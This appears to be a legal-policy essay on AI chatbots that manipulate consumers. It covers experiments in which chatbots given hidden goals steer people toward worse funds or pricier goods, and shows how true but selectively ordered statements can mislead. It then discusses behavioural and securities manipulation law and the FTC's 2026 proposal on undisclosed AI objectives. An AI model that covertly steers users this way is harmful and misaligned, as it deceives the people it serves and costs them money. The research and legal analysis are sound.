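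This is strong evidence of persuasion, but some of the effect may be due to conversation in general. The study compared a chat with a set of cards, and no participants talked to a neutral chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking may have helped people engage more deeply with the technical details, which would be a benefit.

The results do not show financial harm, because neither fund was a wrong choice. The chatbot promoted the stable fund to some people and the risky fund to others, and the odds ratios pool the two groups. Investing the bonus is also hard to count as a loss. Participants believed that an invested dollar could double, stay the same or fall by half. If doubling and halving were equally likely, investing would be worth more on average than keeping the dollar, so people whom the chatbot encouraged to invest may have made the better choice.

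The effect also depended on the topic. When participants chose between two food supplements, the chatbot without the tactics strengthened existing preferences less often than the cards did (odds ratio 0.73). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health may have made it less engaging, and that the health cards, which looked like user reviews, may have been unusually convincing. Results from India also differed from the British and American results in 22 of 24 comparisons. Regulators should therefore be cautious about applying evidence from one product or country to another.

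### When the choice costs money

In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) gave each of 265 participants €15 to spend on an item of clothing from Amazon and let them keep the change. One group used ordinary search, one used ChatGPT, one used Gemini, and one used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer shoppers towards more expensive products within the budget. People who used chatbots spent more than people who searched for themselves. The increase was largest with the steering chatbot, at more than €1 on average, but the products people bought had no better ratings on Amazon.

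Zac and Gal give two explanations. Amazon's search tends to favour best sellers, while the chatbots favoured well-known brands, which often cost more. The steering chatbot also used slightly warmer language. It asked one person who wanted a black T-shirt about trying something "a little more premium". Chatbot users spent more even though they reported less trust than search users and found the task harder.

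An extra euro is a meaningful amount, about 7% of the budget. Whether shoppers lost out depends on how well ratings measure quality. Ratings are a rough guide, because people who pay more for a shirt may expect more from it and rate it more strictly. Some shoppers may also have wanted the brand. The extra spending is hard to attribute to manipulation, because people also spent more when they used the ordinary chatbots, which had no instructions to raise spending.

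Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided disputes over which option was better by making one worse whatever happened. Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index and differed only in their fees. The first fund took 2 units from each contribution and 9% of the final value, while the second took 6 units and 3%.

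Which fund is better depends on the size of the contribution. For someone who invests 45 units each period, the first fund leaves (45 − 2) × 0.91, or 39.13 units, before any growth, and the second leaves (45 − 6) × 0.97, or 37.83. Both funds follow the same index, so growth multiplies the two figures equally, and this investor ends up about 3% poorer with the second fund however the market performs. For contributions above about 67 units, the second fund is better. An investor's attitude to risk does not change which fund is better.

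Without advice, 64% of participants chose the better fund. The researchers instructed a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, a small and fast OpenAI model, to promote one of the two funds. With about 300 people in each chatbot group, 87% chose correctly when it promoted the better fund, but only 34% did when it promoted the worse one. Separately, the researchers asked the model 1,000 times which fund was better for a randomly drawn contribution. It was right 99% of the time, so the wrong advice came from the instructions and not from an inability to identify the better fund.

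Greubel and colleagues also tested human advisers, who earned a commission if the investor chose the fund they promoted. When ordinary participants acted as advisers and promoted the worse fund, 49% of investors still chose the better one. In a smaller test with professional financial advisers, the gap between people and the chatbot was narrower but still present. Presenting the chatbot as belonging to a bank and disclosing a financial interest made no significant difference.

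This experiment has the clearest evidence of financial harm of those described here, although the stakes were so small that the typical loss was a few pence. It also suggests how a chatbot could cause such harm with true statements. To sell the second fund to someone who contributes 45 units, the chatbot need only point out that the fund's management fee is 3% and its rival's is 9%. Both figures are correct, but a customer who relies on them will choose the worse fund. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar call this kind of ordering manipulation by mislaid priorities. It requires the customer to give too little weight to the other fee, but not to misjudge risk.

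### Does manipulation do the persuading?

The experiments offer little support for the idea that chatbots that manipulate more usually persuade more. This pattern would be expected if chatbots changed people's choices mainly by exploiting their weaknesses.

In the study by Sabour and colleagues, giving the chatbot a list of psychological tactics made almost no difference to the share of decisions that shifted for the worse. For purchases, the share was 60% with the list and 61% without it. However, the researchers gave both versions of the chatbot the user's personality scores and told them to consider the vulnerabilities that went with those traits. Both versions were therefore manipulative, so this comparison cannot show how well an honest chatbot with the same hidden goal would have done.

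Akbulut and colleagues checked the conversations about public policy for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's positions. Their odds ratios, again compared with cards, were 2.10 and 1.83, a difference that was not statistically significant.

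The association with belief change varied by cue. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change a participant's belief, while those in which the model maligned other groups or cast doubt on the participant's sources of information were more likely to. None of the cues had a significant association with what participants did afterwards, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

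These correlations could mislead in either direction. A chatbot might appeal to fear because a participant is already resisting, which would make the appeal look useless even if it helped a little. The counts, made by a language model, are also imperfect. The model's classifications were right about 95% of the time on clear examples but matched human judgments only 57% of the time on examples chosen to be difficult.

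For the warranty chatbot, which cues the researchers counted matters more than how accurately they counted them. They defined an appeal to fear as one that exaggerates a real danger or invents a new one. A true, vivid story about a flooded kitchen might not qualify, and none of the eight cues covers putting the 1% figure last. A chatbot could therefore score zero on this test and still use both techniques to make the $18 cover look like a bargain.

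The model behind the 8.8% figure still had a secret goal, so the figure is not a model's natural rate of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations in which another language model played the participant. In these, manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate, 22.3% when it had only the hidden goal, and 1.9% when its task was simply to help the participant reach a decision. So a company that gives a chatbot something to sell can get a good deal of manipulation without asking for it.

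It is harder to say how common such conduct is in products that people use. Benchmarks such as DarkBench (Kran et al., 2025) test language models for manipulative design patterns, including flattery and tricks for keeping users engaged. Akbulut and colleagues point out that these benchmarks measure what a model writes and cannot establish whether the text changes anyone's mind. A high score would be evidence of attempted manipulation, but a regulator would still need a study with people to prove harm.

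Research on political persuasion presents a stronger challenge to the exploitation account. Akbulut and colleagues describe large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who found that the number of facts in a chatbot's replies did more to persuade people than personalisation or model size. Personalisation had only small effects. By contrast, Matz and colleagues (2024) found that AI-written messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. The results may differ partly because the two groups defined and applied personalisation differently.

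The financial experiment by Greubel and colleagues is consistent with the view that arguments matter. The chatbot and the human advisers used similar arguments and made clear recommendations about equally often. The chatbot's messages were longer and more analytical in style, but this explained little of its advantage. GPT-5 mini, which also wrote the chatbot's messages, rated how persuasive each conversation was. These ratings explained considerably more of the advantage, but they may be biased toward the model's own style.

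These findings weaken the view that chatbots persuade by finding each person's psychological weak spot more than the view that they persuade by choosing which facts to mention. A dense, accurate but one-sided reply about fund fees would count as factual persuasion in an experiment, and could still leave a small saver with the wrong fund. It might also count as manipulation under Noggle's definition, if it led the saver to pay attention to the wrong thing. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, the seller would also have to hide the influence.

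If lawmakers banned a list of tactics, much of the effect on people's choices would probably remain. In the experiments by Sabour and colleagues and by Akbulut and colleagues, giving a chatbot a hidden goal alone produced most of the effect of giving it both a hidden goal and a list of tactics. An investigator may learn more from a chatbot's instructions and from what its customers buy than from searching its replies for guilt trips.

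### What has not been tested

None of these experiments isolates a bias about probability or risk. The products in Sabour and colleagues' experiment differed in price, features and reliability, so a change in preference could have had many causes. Akbulut and colleagues offered a choice between a safe and a risky fund but did not report how likely participants thought a bad year was. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, the chance of a rise in the index was the same for both funds, and the costly mistake was about fees.

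*Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on forecasting share prices. Participants were willing to pay more for advice from algorithms than for advice from financial experts or other participants. The algorithms' forecasts were no better, so participants overpaid. A company could profit from this error by charging more for advice labelled as AI. However, misjudging an adviser's reliability is different from misjudging a probability, such as treating a 1% risk as if it were 4%.

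A direct test could use the warranty chatbot. Researchers would give participants real money and an appliance with a 1% chance of a $500 breakdown, then offer them a warranty for $18. One group would see only the price and the odds. A second would get the same facts from a chatbot that stated them plainly, and comparing these two groups would show the effect of the conversation itself. A third would talk to a chatbot that told true, vivid stories about breakdowns and mentioned the odds last. Comparing the second and third groups would show the combined effect of the stories and the order, and false statements could not explain a difference because neither chatbot would make any. Varying the stories and the order separately would show which of them mattered.

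The researchers would also need to ask participants how likely they thought a breakdown was, to separate buyers who overestimated the risk from buyers who knew it was 1% but gave it too much weight. Sales could be the same in both cases, but a law against deception would apply much more easily to the first.

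## The two meanings of market manipulation in law

American lawyers use "market manipulation" in two senses that have little in common. Behavioural market manipulation is Hanson and Kysar's term for firms profiting from consumers' predictable errors of judgment, as when a shop sells overpriced cover by making a 1% risk seem larger. The term belongs to a theory about why markets fail, and no statute bans the practice by that name. Securities manipulation is the offence of creating a false or artificial price or appearance of trading in a financial market, and people can go to prison for it.

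### Why competition might reward manipulation

In the 1990s, scholars of product liability disagreed over whether consumers underestimate or overestimate the risks of products. Hanson and Kysar thought that psychological research could not settle the question. The same person may underestimate the danger of a power mower, because they are steering it, and overestimate the danger of a product that was on last night's news. Their argument requires only that consumers' errors are systematic and that sellers can influence those errors. In research they cite, 97% of consumers rated themselves average or better at avoiding bicycle or power-mower accidents, and an advertiser can exploit that confidence.

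Hanson and Kysar then argue that sellers gain when a product seems safer than it is. Suppose a power tool sells for $100 and has a 1% chance of causing an injury that costs its owner $500. The tool costs its owner $105 on average, so someone who values it at $103 should not buy it. If advertising persuades that person that the chance of injury is only 0.2%, the tool seems to cost $101. The manufacturer makes a sale, and the buyer loses $2 on average. They call this cost externalisation because the manufacturer has shifted part of the product's cost to someone who doesn't notice it.

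The economist Milton Friedman defended the assumption that firms maximise profit. He argued that firms which don't will fail, so the survivors act as if they had done the calculations. Hanson and Kysar use the same reasoning to argue that competition leads firms to manipulate consumers. If advertising that hides risk sells more tools, the firms that use it will grow and those that refuse will shrink. The survivors will act as if they had read the psychological literature, even if none of their employees has heard of it.

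Hanson and Kysar therefore think warnings will not solve the problem. Even if a regulator sets the wording of the label, the manufacturer still controls the advertisements, packaging and price. Warnings can also backfire. They describe research by the psychologists Weinstein and Klein, who found that people became more optimistic about their own health after seeing a list of the worst risk factors, apparently because they compared themselves with an extreme case. A manufacturer could publish such a list to appear responsible while making consumers more optimistic about their own risks.

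Their preferred remedy is enterprise liability, which makes manufacturers pay for all the injuries their products cause, regardless of fault. The maker of the power tool would expect to pay $5 in compensation per tool and would raise the price to $105. The buyer who values the tool at $103 would turn it down, even while believing the risk is one in 500. Enterprise liability therefore corrects the buyer's decision without correcting the belief, and it removes the manufacturer's reason for encouraging that belief.

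### The evidence from tobacco

Much of the empirical support comes from cigarette marketing. In their companion article, Hanson and Kysar concluded that decades of marketing had increased demand for cigarettes and reduced smokers' sense of the risk. Low-tar brands are an example. The National Cancer Institute (2001), drawing on the industry's internal documents, reported that addiction made quitting hard, so many smokers were glad to switch to a low-tar brand once advertising convinced them it was a meaningful step towards health.

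Hanson and Kysar's companion article, *Some Evidence of Market Manipulation* (1999), quotes a 1973 memo in which Claude Teague of the cigarette company RJR wrote that a brand for young people should perhaps carry some implied risk and that "the warning label on the package may be a plus". The memo shows that someone in the industry saw how a warning might help sales, but not that the label attracted anyone. The article does, however, cite studies in which parental advisories made violent television programmes more appealing.

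The economist Kip Viscusi disputes the claim that smokers misjudge the risk. In *Written Direct*, his testimony in the US government's lawsuit against Philip Morris and other cigarette companies, he said that people are well aware of the dangers of smoking and act on what they believe. But a smoker may know that cigarettes cause cancer and still be wrong about how much a low-tar brand helps.

The tobacco evidence has a different weakness. In 2006 the judge in that lawsuit found that the companies had defrauded the public, including about low-tar cigarettes. Because the industry that best illustrates the theory was also lying, it is hard to tell how much it could have achieved with true statements alone.

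### Objections to the theory and its remedy

In *Product-Related Risk and Cognitive Biases*, the law professors Henderson and Rachlinski (2000) consider it almost obvious that some manufacturers try to manipulate consumers, but they doubt that the manipulation works often enough to justify rebuilding the law. Excluding cigarettes, they counted 38 specific examples in the two 1999 articles and judged that only seven related to hiding risk. The rest were ordinary sales tactics, such as prices ending in nine, or false advertising.

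They add that consumers have learned to ignore advertisements. Economists had similarly argued that people in markets generally behave more rationally with practice. Hanson and Kysar reply that the biases are hard to unlearn and that sellers have a strong incentive to look for situations in which people still make mistakes. Even if biases affect only a small share of all decisions, they might affect most decisions to buy optional extras for a new car, because dealers know that customers are careless about money at that point.

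Whether people learn probably depends on the product. Of every 100 customers who buy the $18 warranty, about 99 never have a breakdown, so they can learn almost nothing from experience about whether the risk was 1% or 4%. Sports bettors get results every weekend, but the frequent bettors in the study by Brown and colleagues still expected to break even despite past losses.

Competition can also push sellers to exaggerate risk. Henderson and Rachlinski point out that a tyre company that shows a baby riding in one of its tyres wants drivers to worry more about accidents. A seller of safety profits from fear even if the fear puts some people off driving. The same is true of the warranty chatbot. Hanson and Kysar's account of manipulation can cover it, since they mention extended service contracts as products whose sellers may exaggerate risk. Enterprise liability is less suited to this problem.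 Henderson and Rachlinski argue that if manufacturers had to compensate every injury, buyers would often not realise that they were already covered, and companies could frighten them into paying for further protection.

The most practical objection is that enterprise liability would work like compulsory insurance and have the usual problems of insurance. Careful and reckless drivers would pay the same surcharge on a new car. Careful drivers would keep their old cars longer or take the train, so a larger share of buyers would be reckless and the surcharge would rise. Courts would also struggle to decide which product had caused an injury. Henderson and Rachlinski imagine a drunk driver who swerves to avoid a skateboarder, breaks through a barrier and hits a parked tractor-trailer. The makers of the car, the drink, the skateboard, the barrier and the trailer could each be asked to pay. Under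 existing law, courts narrow the list by looking for a defect or fault, but enterprise liability drops both tests.

They concede that strict liability might work for products whose users can do little to reduce the risk, such as cigarettes and prescription drugs. They also note that product liability law already considers advertising. In *Leichtamer v. American Motors* (1981), Ohio's Supreme Court upheld an award to people hurt when their Jeep overturned on an off-road slope. The court treated commercials that dared drivers to climb steep hills as evidence of how the company should have expected people to use the vehicle.

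In a reply published in 2000, Hanson and Kysar rejected these criticisms and concluded that the case for enterprise liability "remains remarkably strong". American courts have not adopted enterprise liability as a general rule for products. Some later scholars doubt even the existing liability system. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that for many widely sold products, market forces and regulation already encourage safety, so liability may add little, while litigation costs raise prices.

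For the three cases here, the diagnosis is more useful than the remedy. Enterprise liability compensates people for injuries, but the warranty customer overpaid by $13 and the bettor lost a stake, so there is no accident for the seller to insure. A law aimed at these losses would have to address the price or the sales method.

### What digital selling adds

Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, describes behavioural market manipulation as "nudging for profit" and finds that the idea had made little difference to consumer law in 15 years. A database search found 238 documents citing Hanson and Kysar's first article, all but three of them secondary sources such as law review articles. One court and no regulators had cited it. Calo also found very few enforcement cases that referred to cognitive bias. Negative option marketing keeps charging customers until they cancel. The Federal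 Trade Commission brought its first case over the unfairness of this practice only in 2011, and the website involved was close to fraudulent anyway.

Part of Calo's explanation is that the stakes had been low, since neither the customer's loss nor the firm's gain is large when a customer pays slightly too much or buys something on impulse. That fairly describes a single $13 overpayment, but it is less true of betting. Someone who stakes $20 a week on five-leg parlays instead of single bets loses about $167 more a year on average, and heavy bettors stake far more than $20 a week.

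Calo expected technology to make market manipulation a bigger problem, because customers now deal with firms through devices and software that firms design. These systems record what each customer looked at, bought and almost bought. The firm also controls everything on the screen. Apple's redesigned download progress bar, for example, used an animation that made downloads seem faster. Firms can also reach people through their phones all day, instead of waiting for them to go shopping. This puts phone owners in much the same position as people who buy from door-to-door sellers. In 1972 the Federal Trade Commission gave those buyers time to cancel, partly because they had not chosen when to enter the market.

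Personalisation matters most to Calo's argument. Psychologists discovered biases by guessing at an error and testing for it, and documented a few dozen over several decades. A company with millions of sales records can search them for any pattern that predicts a purchase, without guessing first. Calo suggests it could find many thousands of errors, some specific to a few customers. The betting app's response to near misses is one such pattern.

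This also changes Hanson and Kysar's argument about competition, which relied on manipulative firms driving out the others. That process could take years and might not happen at all in an industry with few rivals. A recommender system that learns from revenue selects among offers in the same way within one company, so even a monopolist may end up exploiting its customers' biases.

### Prices set to a misperception

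A system can personalise the price as well as the pitch, and Bar-Gill pointed out that customers may then pay more because of their own misperceptions. Suppose two people are considering the warranty, which is worth $5 to each of them on average. One treats the 1% risk as 4% and would pay up to $20, while the other treats it as 2.4% and would pay up to $12. If the shop charges everyone $18, only the first person buys, and overpays by $13. If the chatbot quotes $19.50 to the first and $11.50 to the second, both buy, and together they overpay by $21.

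Economists often defend personalised prices by arguing that they bring in customers whom a single price would exclude. That defence works if the second customer really gets $7 worth of peace of mind on top of the expected payout. It fails if the $7 is a mistake, because the customer has then paid $11.50 for something worth $5. If the insurer spends $3 on running each policy, the extra sale wastes that $3.

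Competition would fix only part of this. A rival that offered the same cover for $8 would take both customers, but they would still be paying $8 for something worth $5. If the rival told them the true odds, neither it nor any other seller would make the sale. Sellers therefore have a reason to undercut each other but little reason to correct the mistake that creates the demand.

### The offence of securities manipulation

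The financial offence is instead meant to stop traders from faking the price and trading volume of a share, which investors treat as evidence of what other people think the company is worth. In a wash sale, for example, the same person is on both sides of the trade, so the record shows a purchase even though the owner has not changed.

Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 extends the ban to some genuine trades. It has three elements:

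- a person carries out a series of transactions in a security, alone or with others;
- the transactions create actual or apparent active trading, or raise or lower the price;
- the person's purpose is to induce others to buy or sell.

Someone whose purchases push a small company's share price from $2 to $3 breaks this rule if they are buying so that other people will notice the rise and buy too, but not if they are buying because they like the company's prospects.

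Section 10(b) of the same Act is broader. It prohibits manipulative or deceptive devices that break Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules and are used in connection with buying or selling a security. The main rule, Rule 10b-5, bans schemes to defraud, false or misleading statements of material fact, and practices that operate as a fraud.

The Supreme Court has read "manipulative" narrowly. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), it called the word "virtually a term of art" for intentional conduct that deceives investors by controlling or artificially affecting prices, so negligence is not enough. In *Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977), a majority owner forced out the remaining shareholders for $150 a share, although they believed their shares were worth at least $772. The Court held that this was neither deceptive nor manipulative, since the company had disclosed the relevant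 facts. *Manipulation Under Section 10(b)* (1988) traces how the Court came to confine the section to deceptive conduct. *Santa Fe* makes it hard to use section 10(b) against exploitation in general, because a firm can disclose everything and still offer a terrible deal.

Lower courts disagree about whether genuine trades alone can ever be illegal manipulation. Fox and Glosten (2018), in *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, call this the central question in this area of law and report a sharp split among the federal appeals courts. In *United States v. Mulheren* (1991), prosecutors said that a trader had bought 75,000 shares to push the price up to $45 as a favour to Ivan Boesky, a speculator who wanted to sell at that price. The appeals court in New York overturned the conviction for lack of evidence and expressed misgivings about the government's theory. In *ATSI Communications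 v. Shaar Fund* (2007), the same court held that heavy short selling, which is a bet that a price will fall, is not manipulative unless the trader does something more to create a false impression of supply or demand. By contrast, in *Markowski v. SEC* (2001), the appeals court in Washington upheld penalties against brokers who had propped up a share price with real bids and purchases, and said that a trader's purpose alone could make trading manipulative.

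### One saver or many

An investment assistant that talks one saver into a riskier fund does not fit the offence of market manipulation. The saver makes a mistake, but their $1,000 will hardly move any price, and other investors receive no false signal. Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements does protect individual investors, but it addresses deception rather than manipulation.

The position may change if one system advises many people. Suppose an assistant with 200,000 users persuades 5% of them to invest $500 each in the same small company, generating $5 million of orders. If the company's shares normally trade at $1 million a day, the price will probably jump, and people who have never used the assistant will see what looks like widespread independent interest.

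Something similar happened without an AI adviser in early 2021, when small investors on Reddit bought shares in the video game retailer GameStop and drove the price up sharply. Epstein (2021), in *Stopping Gamestop's "Gamestonk"*, calls this open collusion against the hedge funds that had bet on a fall, and argues that courts should prohibit manipulation carried out through ordinary trades. But the Reddit users discussed their plans in public and spent their own money. An assistant's users might not know that it was giving thousands of others the same advice, which makes the appearance of independent demand more misleading.

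Even so, section 9(a)(2) fits awkwardly. It covers people who trade in order to attract other buyers, whereas the assistant attracts the buyers directly, and they do the trading. The case would be much stronger if the firm bought the shares first, used the assistant to create demand and sold at the higher price. It would also be stronger if the firm carried out its users' orders and timed them to make the price jump. A rush of savers into an ordinary mutual fund does not by itself raise the price they pay, because the fund sells new shares at the value of its holdings, but the price of a small company's shares is easier to raise.

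Intent is also difficult to prove. If a manager told the assistant to push up the price, the instruction would be strong evidence of intent. But if the system learned to concentrate its users in one stock because doing so increased the firm's revenue, no person may have had the purpose that section 9(a)(2) requires. Most appeals courts accept recklessness under Rule 10b-5, so a firm that saw the pattern and let it continue would be at greater risk under that rule. Prosecutors or investors would still have to show a false signal to the market.

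| Case | Behavioural market manipulation | Securities manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty chatbot | Yes, by making a risk seem larger | No, since the appliance cover is not a traded security |
| Betting app | Yes, even if nobody intended it | No, since a bet with a sportsbook is not a security |
| Investment assistant | Yes, if stressing recent gains makes the risk seem smaller | Not for one saver; possibly for a mass of users whom the firm steers into one thinly traded share |

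Under the middle column's assumptions, customers misjudge the risk and the firm profits as a result, but there is no penalty. A lawyer who wanted to sue over the warranty or the parlay would need another doctrine.

### The SEC's withdrawn proposal

In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule that would have avoided most of these problems for the investment assistant. It covered brokers and investment advisers who used predictive technology in their dealings with investors. According to *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), a summary by the law firm Vedder Price, the rule was meant to stop firms from using such technology to influence investors in ways that benefited the firm and harmed investors.

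The definition of the technology was very wide. As quoted in *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations*, it included any "algorithm, model, correlation matrix, or similar method or process" that the firm used to predict or guide investment behaviour. A conflict of interest would have existed whenever the technology took the firm's interest into account. The firm would have had to test for such conflicts and eliminate any that put its interest ahead of the investor's, or neutralise their effect. Telling investors about the conflict would not have been enough.

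Under that rule, it would have been enough to prove that the assistant favoured the riskier fund because the fund paid the firm more, whether a manager had written that preference into the instructions or the assistant had learned it from revenue data. Nobody would have needed to prove that the assistant had said anything false, moved a market price or exploited a particular bias. The firm could not have pleaded ignorance, because it would have had a duty to test the assistant. But the rule could also have applied to simple tools that nobody would call manipulative, such as a spreadsheet that a broker uses to decide which clients to call.

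The SEC never adopted the proposal. On June 12, 2025, the commission announced that it was withdrawing 14 proposals, including this one, as Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* reports. The SEC's rule page (2025) gives June 17 as the effective date. The page labels the entry "Final", which refers to the withdrawal and does not mean that the rule is in force. The SEC's notice, *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions*, states that the commission did not intend to issue final rules on these proposals and that any future action would begin with a new proposal.

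Older duties still apply. An investment adviser owes clients a fiduciary duty to put their interests first and to disclose conflicts fully enough for them to give informed consent. Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they make a recommendation. An assistant that urges a particular saver to buy a particular fund is probably making a recommendation. An app that puts last month's best-performing funds at the top of the screen is less clearly making one, although the effect on the saver may be much the same.

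## Deception when every statement is true

The duties of brokers and investment advisers don't protect someone who buys a warranty or places a bet. Those customers depend on general consumer law, and its main tool in the United States is the ban on deception in section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, must show that the seller was likely to give reasonable customers a false belief about something that mattered to them, but it doesn't have to show that the seller lied. A chatbot can create such a belief with true statements. But it can also sell an overpriced warranty to a customer who believes nothing false, and the ban doesn't apply to that sale.

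### The test

The FTC set out its test in a policy statement in 1983. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, describes three elements:

- a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead the consumer;
- the consumer whose reaction counts is one acting reasonably in the circumstances;
- the representation, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about the product.

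The FTC has to show that a claim is likely to mislead customers, but not that the seller intended to mislead them or that any customer was actually misled.

A representation includes whatever an advertisement implies. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), written for a technology policy think tank, explains that the FTC can find an implied claim by reading the advertisement as a whole, looking at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". The FTC can also use outside evidence such as a copy test, in which researchers show people the advertisement and ask what they took it to mean.

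Courts have found true statements deceptive for decades. In the 1940s, Reader's Digest published laboratory tests of leading cigarettes and told readers that the differences in tar and nicotine were too small to matter. Old Gold ranked lowest by a trivial margin, and its maker advertised the result. In *P. Lorillard Co. v. FTC* (1950), a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's order against the advertisements. The ranking was accurate, but smokers would have concluded that Old Gold was less harmful, which was the opposite of the article's point. In *Kraft v. FTC* (1992), Kraft had truthfully advertised that each of its cheese slices was made from five ounces of milk. Viewers could infer that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, but about 30% of the calcium is lost in processing, so a slice had only as much as about three and a half ounces. The FTC won that case too.

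Omissions are harder to classify as deceptive. A half-truth, such as the Old Gold ranking without the article's conclusion, deceives because the missing fact changes the meaning of what the seller did say. Silence can also deceive if the setting gives it a meaning, but the FTC may need evidence that customers drew the wrong conclusion. Szóka and colleagues mention a complaint that the FTC dismissed because its lawyers had not shown that buyers of unmarked products in Alaska wrongly took them to be the handmade work of Alaska Natives. In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC found a tractor maker's silence about a rare fuel hazard unfair rather than deceptive. It reasoned that consumers have many mistaken ideas, and that sellers could not be expected to correct every one. This reasoning makes it harder to use deception law against the exploitation of judgment biases, because a bias is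 usually an error the customer already has.

The reasonable consumer is a hypothetical person who sometimes misunderstands things, but not absurdly. In *Heinz W. Kirchner* (1963), the FTC remarked that a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, and that American bakers can sell it under that name anyway. But an advertisement is deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. In *Firestone v. FTC* (1973), about 15% of tyre buyers in a survey took advertisements for "The Safe Tire" to mean that every Firestone tyre was free of defects, and an appeals court thought that was enough. When a seller aims at a particular group, such as children or people with a serious illness, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would react.

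"Reasonable" here describes how people understand a message, not how well they weigh risks. A customer who knows that 1% of appliances break down but acts as if the risk were 4% has still understood the message.

Materiality is often the easiest element to prove. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, since a company is unlikely to pay to make a claim it expects customers to ignore. It can also presume that omissions about health or safety are material. Szóka and colleagues point out that the 1983 statement treats materiality and injury as the same thing, so a customer is injured by choosing differently because of the deception, and an overpayment of $13 would count as injury.

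### The three cases

Suppose the warranty chatbot states the 1% risk clearly and the customer remembers it. Stories about breakdowns may still persuade the customer to buy, but the customer has no false belief, so there is no deception. There is deception if the chatbot never gives the figure and tells story after story about flooded kitchens, because the conversation as a whole then implies that breakdowns are common.

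Researchers could check this with a copy test, showing the conversation to a few hundred shoppers and a plain description of the cover to a few hundred others, then asking both groups how many appliances in 100 break down. If the first group answered 14 and the second answered 5, the chatbot would have caused most of the first group's error. Materiality would be easy to show, because people in Abito and Salant's experiments who learned the true failure rate were willing to pay about half as much for cover.

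The FTC would have a harder case if a customer already wrongly believed that 14 appliances in 100 break down, and the chatbot sold them a warranty without mentioning the rate. Under *International Harvester*, this looks like silence about an error the seller did not create. Abito and Salant found that wrong guesses about breakdown rates explained most of the overpayment for warranties, so deception law may miss the largest part of the problem.

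The betting app gives its customers even less information. It truthfully shows a parlay that turns $1 into $25.42 but omits the 21 cents per dollar that bettors lose on average. The FTC would have a better case if the app's wording made this omission misleading. A heading such as "Best bets for you" suggests that the recommender chose the bets for the customer's benefit, when it chose them for the operator's revenue. A banner reading "So close! Go again" is harder to classify because it states a fact and makes a suggestion, but some bettors may take it to mean that a win has become more likely. Without such wording, the app merely makes its offer when the customer is most likely to misjudge it, and that timing contains no false information.

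Deception law applies most easily to the investment assistant, although the SEC would be the agency more likely to bring the case. A saver who asks where to put some money will normally believe that the answer is meant to help. If the assistant recommends the riskier fund because the firm earns more from it, that belief is false, and the firm's failure to disclose its interest is a misleading omission. Praising the fund's 18% gain last year without mentioning a 20% loss the year before would be a half-truth like those in the Old Gold ads.

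The firm's best defence is that the omission was not material. Greubel and colleagues found that disclosing a financial interest made no significant difference to investors' choices, so the firm could argue that its silence made no difference either. That argument is weaker than it looks, because people may fail to notice or understand a disclosure that would otherwise have mattered to them. A regulator would still have to produce its own evidence to answer it.

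### The FTC's proposal on hidden objectives

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that would apply the deception test to the aims of AI systems. Its commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the proposal and took comments until July 31 (FTC, 2026). The law firm Covington's blog, Inside Privacy (2026), notes that the agency's earlier AI work had mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what a product could do, such as DoNotPay's claims about its "robot lawyer".

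Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* sets out the FTC's reasoning. In the FTC's view, AI companies have told customers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems produce the best output the technology allows. Customers now trust the systems with questions about health, money and relationships, and more than 90% of the time they accept the output without checking it further. The FTC concludes that reasonable consumers expect a system to be accurate and to pursue the goal they give it, unless the company tells them otherwise. A company that steers the output towards a different goal without telling them is therefore likely to deceive them.

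The FTC does not extend this reasoning to hallucinations, which are false outputs caused by the limits of the technology. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a company could still face legal trouble for misstating how often its system hallucinates. But an assistant that accidentally invents a fund's past returns does not deceive anyone about its aims.

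Nearly all the FTC's examples concern ideology. In a December 2025 executive order about state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models, President Trump told the agency to write the statement. One of the FTC's examples is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what it regards as historical injustices. Another concerns Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which can make AI companies liable when customers use their products in ways that lead to discrimination. The FTC expects some companies to alter their models' answers to avoid this liability and hide the change. It would not accept compliance with state law as an excuse, and it suggests that federal law overrides any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers.

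The proposal does not bind anyone. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of agency guidance, and the FTC appears not to have issued a final version by early December 2026. The proposal also has few precedents to build on. TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), a March letter to the agency, counted 13 consumer protection cases about AI on the FTC's website, none of which appeared to have produced a decision on the merits.

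### Steering for money

The FTC's reasoning would apply equally to companies with no ideological motive. Szóka and colleagues quote the draft, in which the agency calls a company's motives for deceiving consumers "irrelevant", whether the company wants profit or influence over public opinion. Inside Privacy likewise describes the FTC's target as undisclosed "ideological or other objectives".

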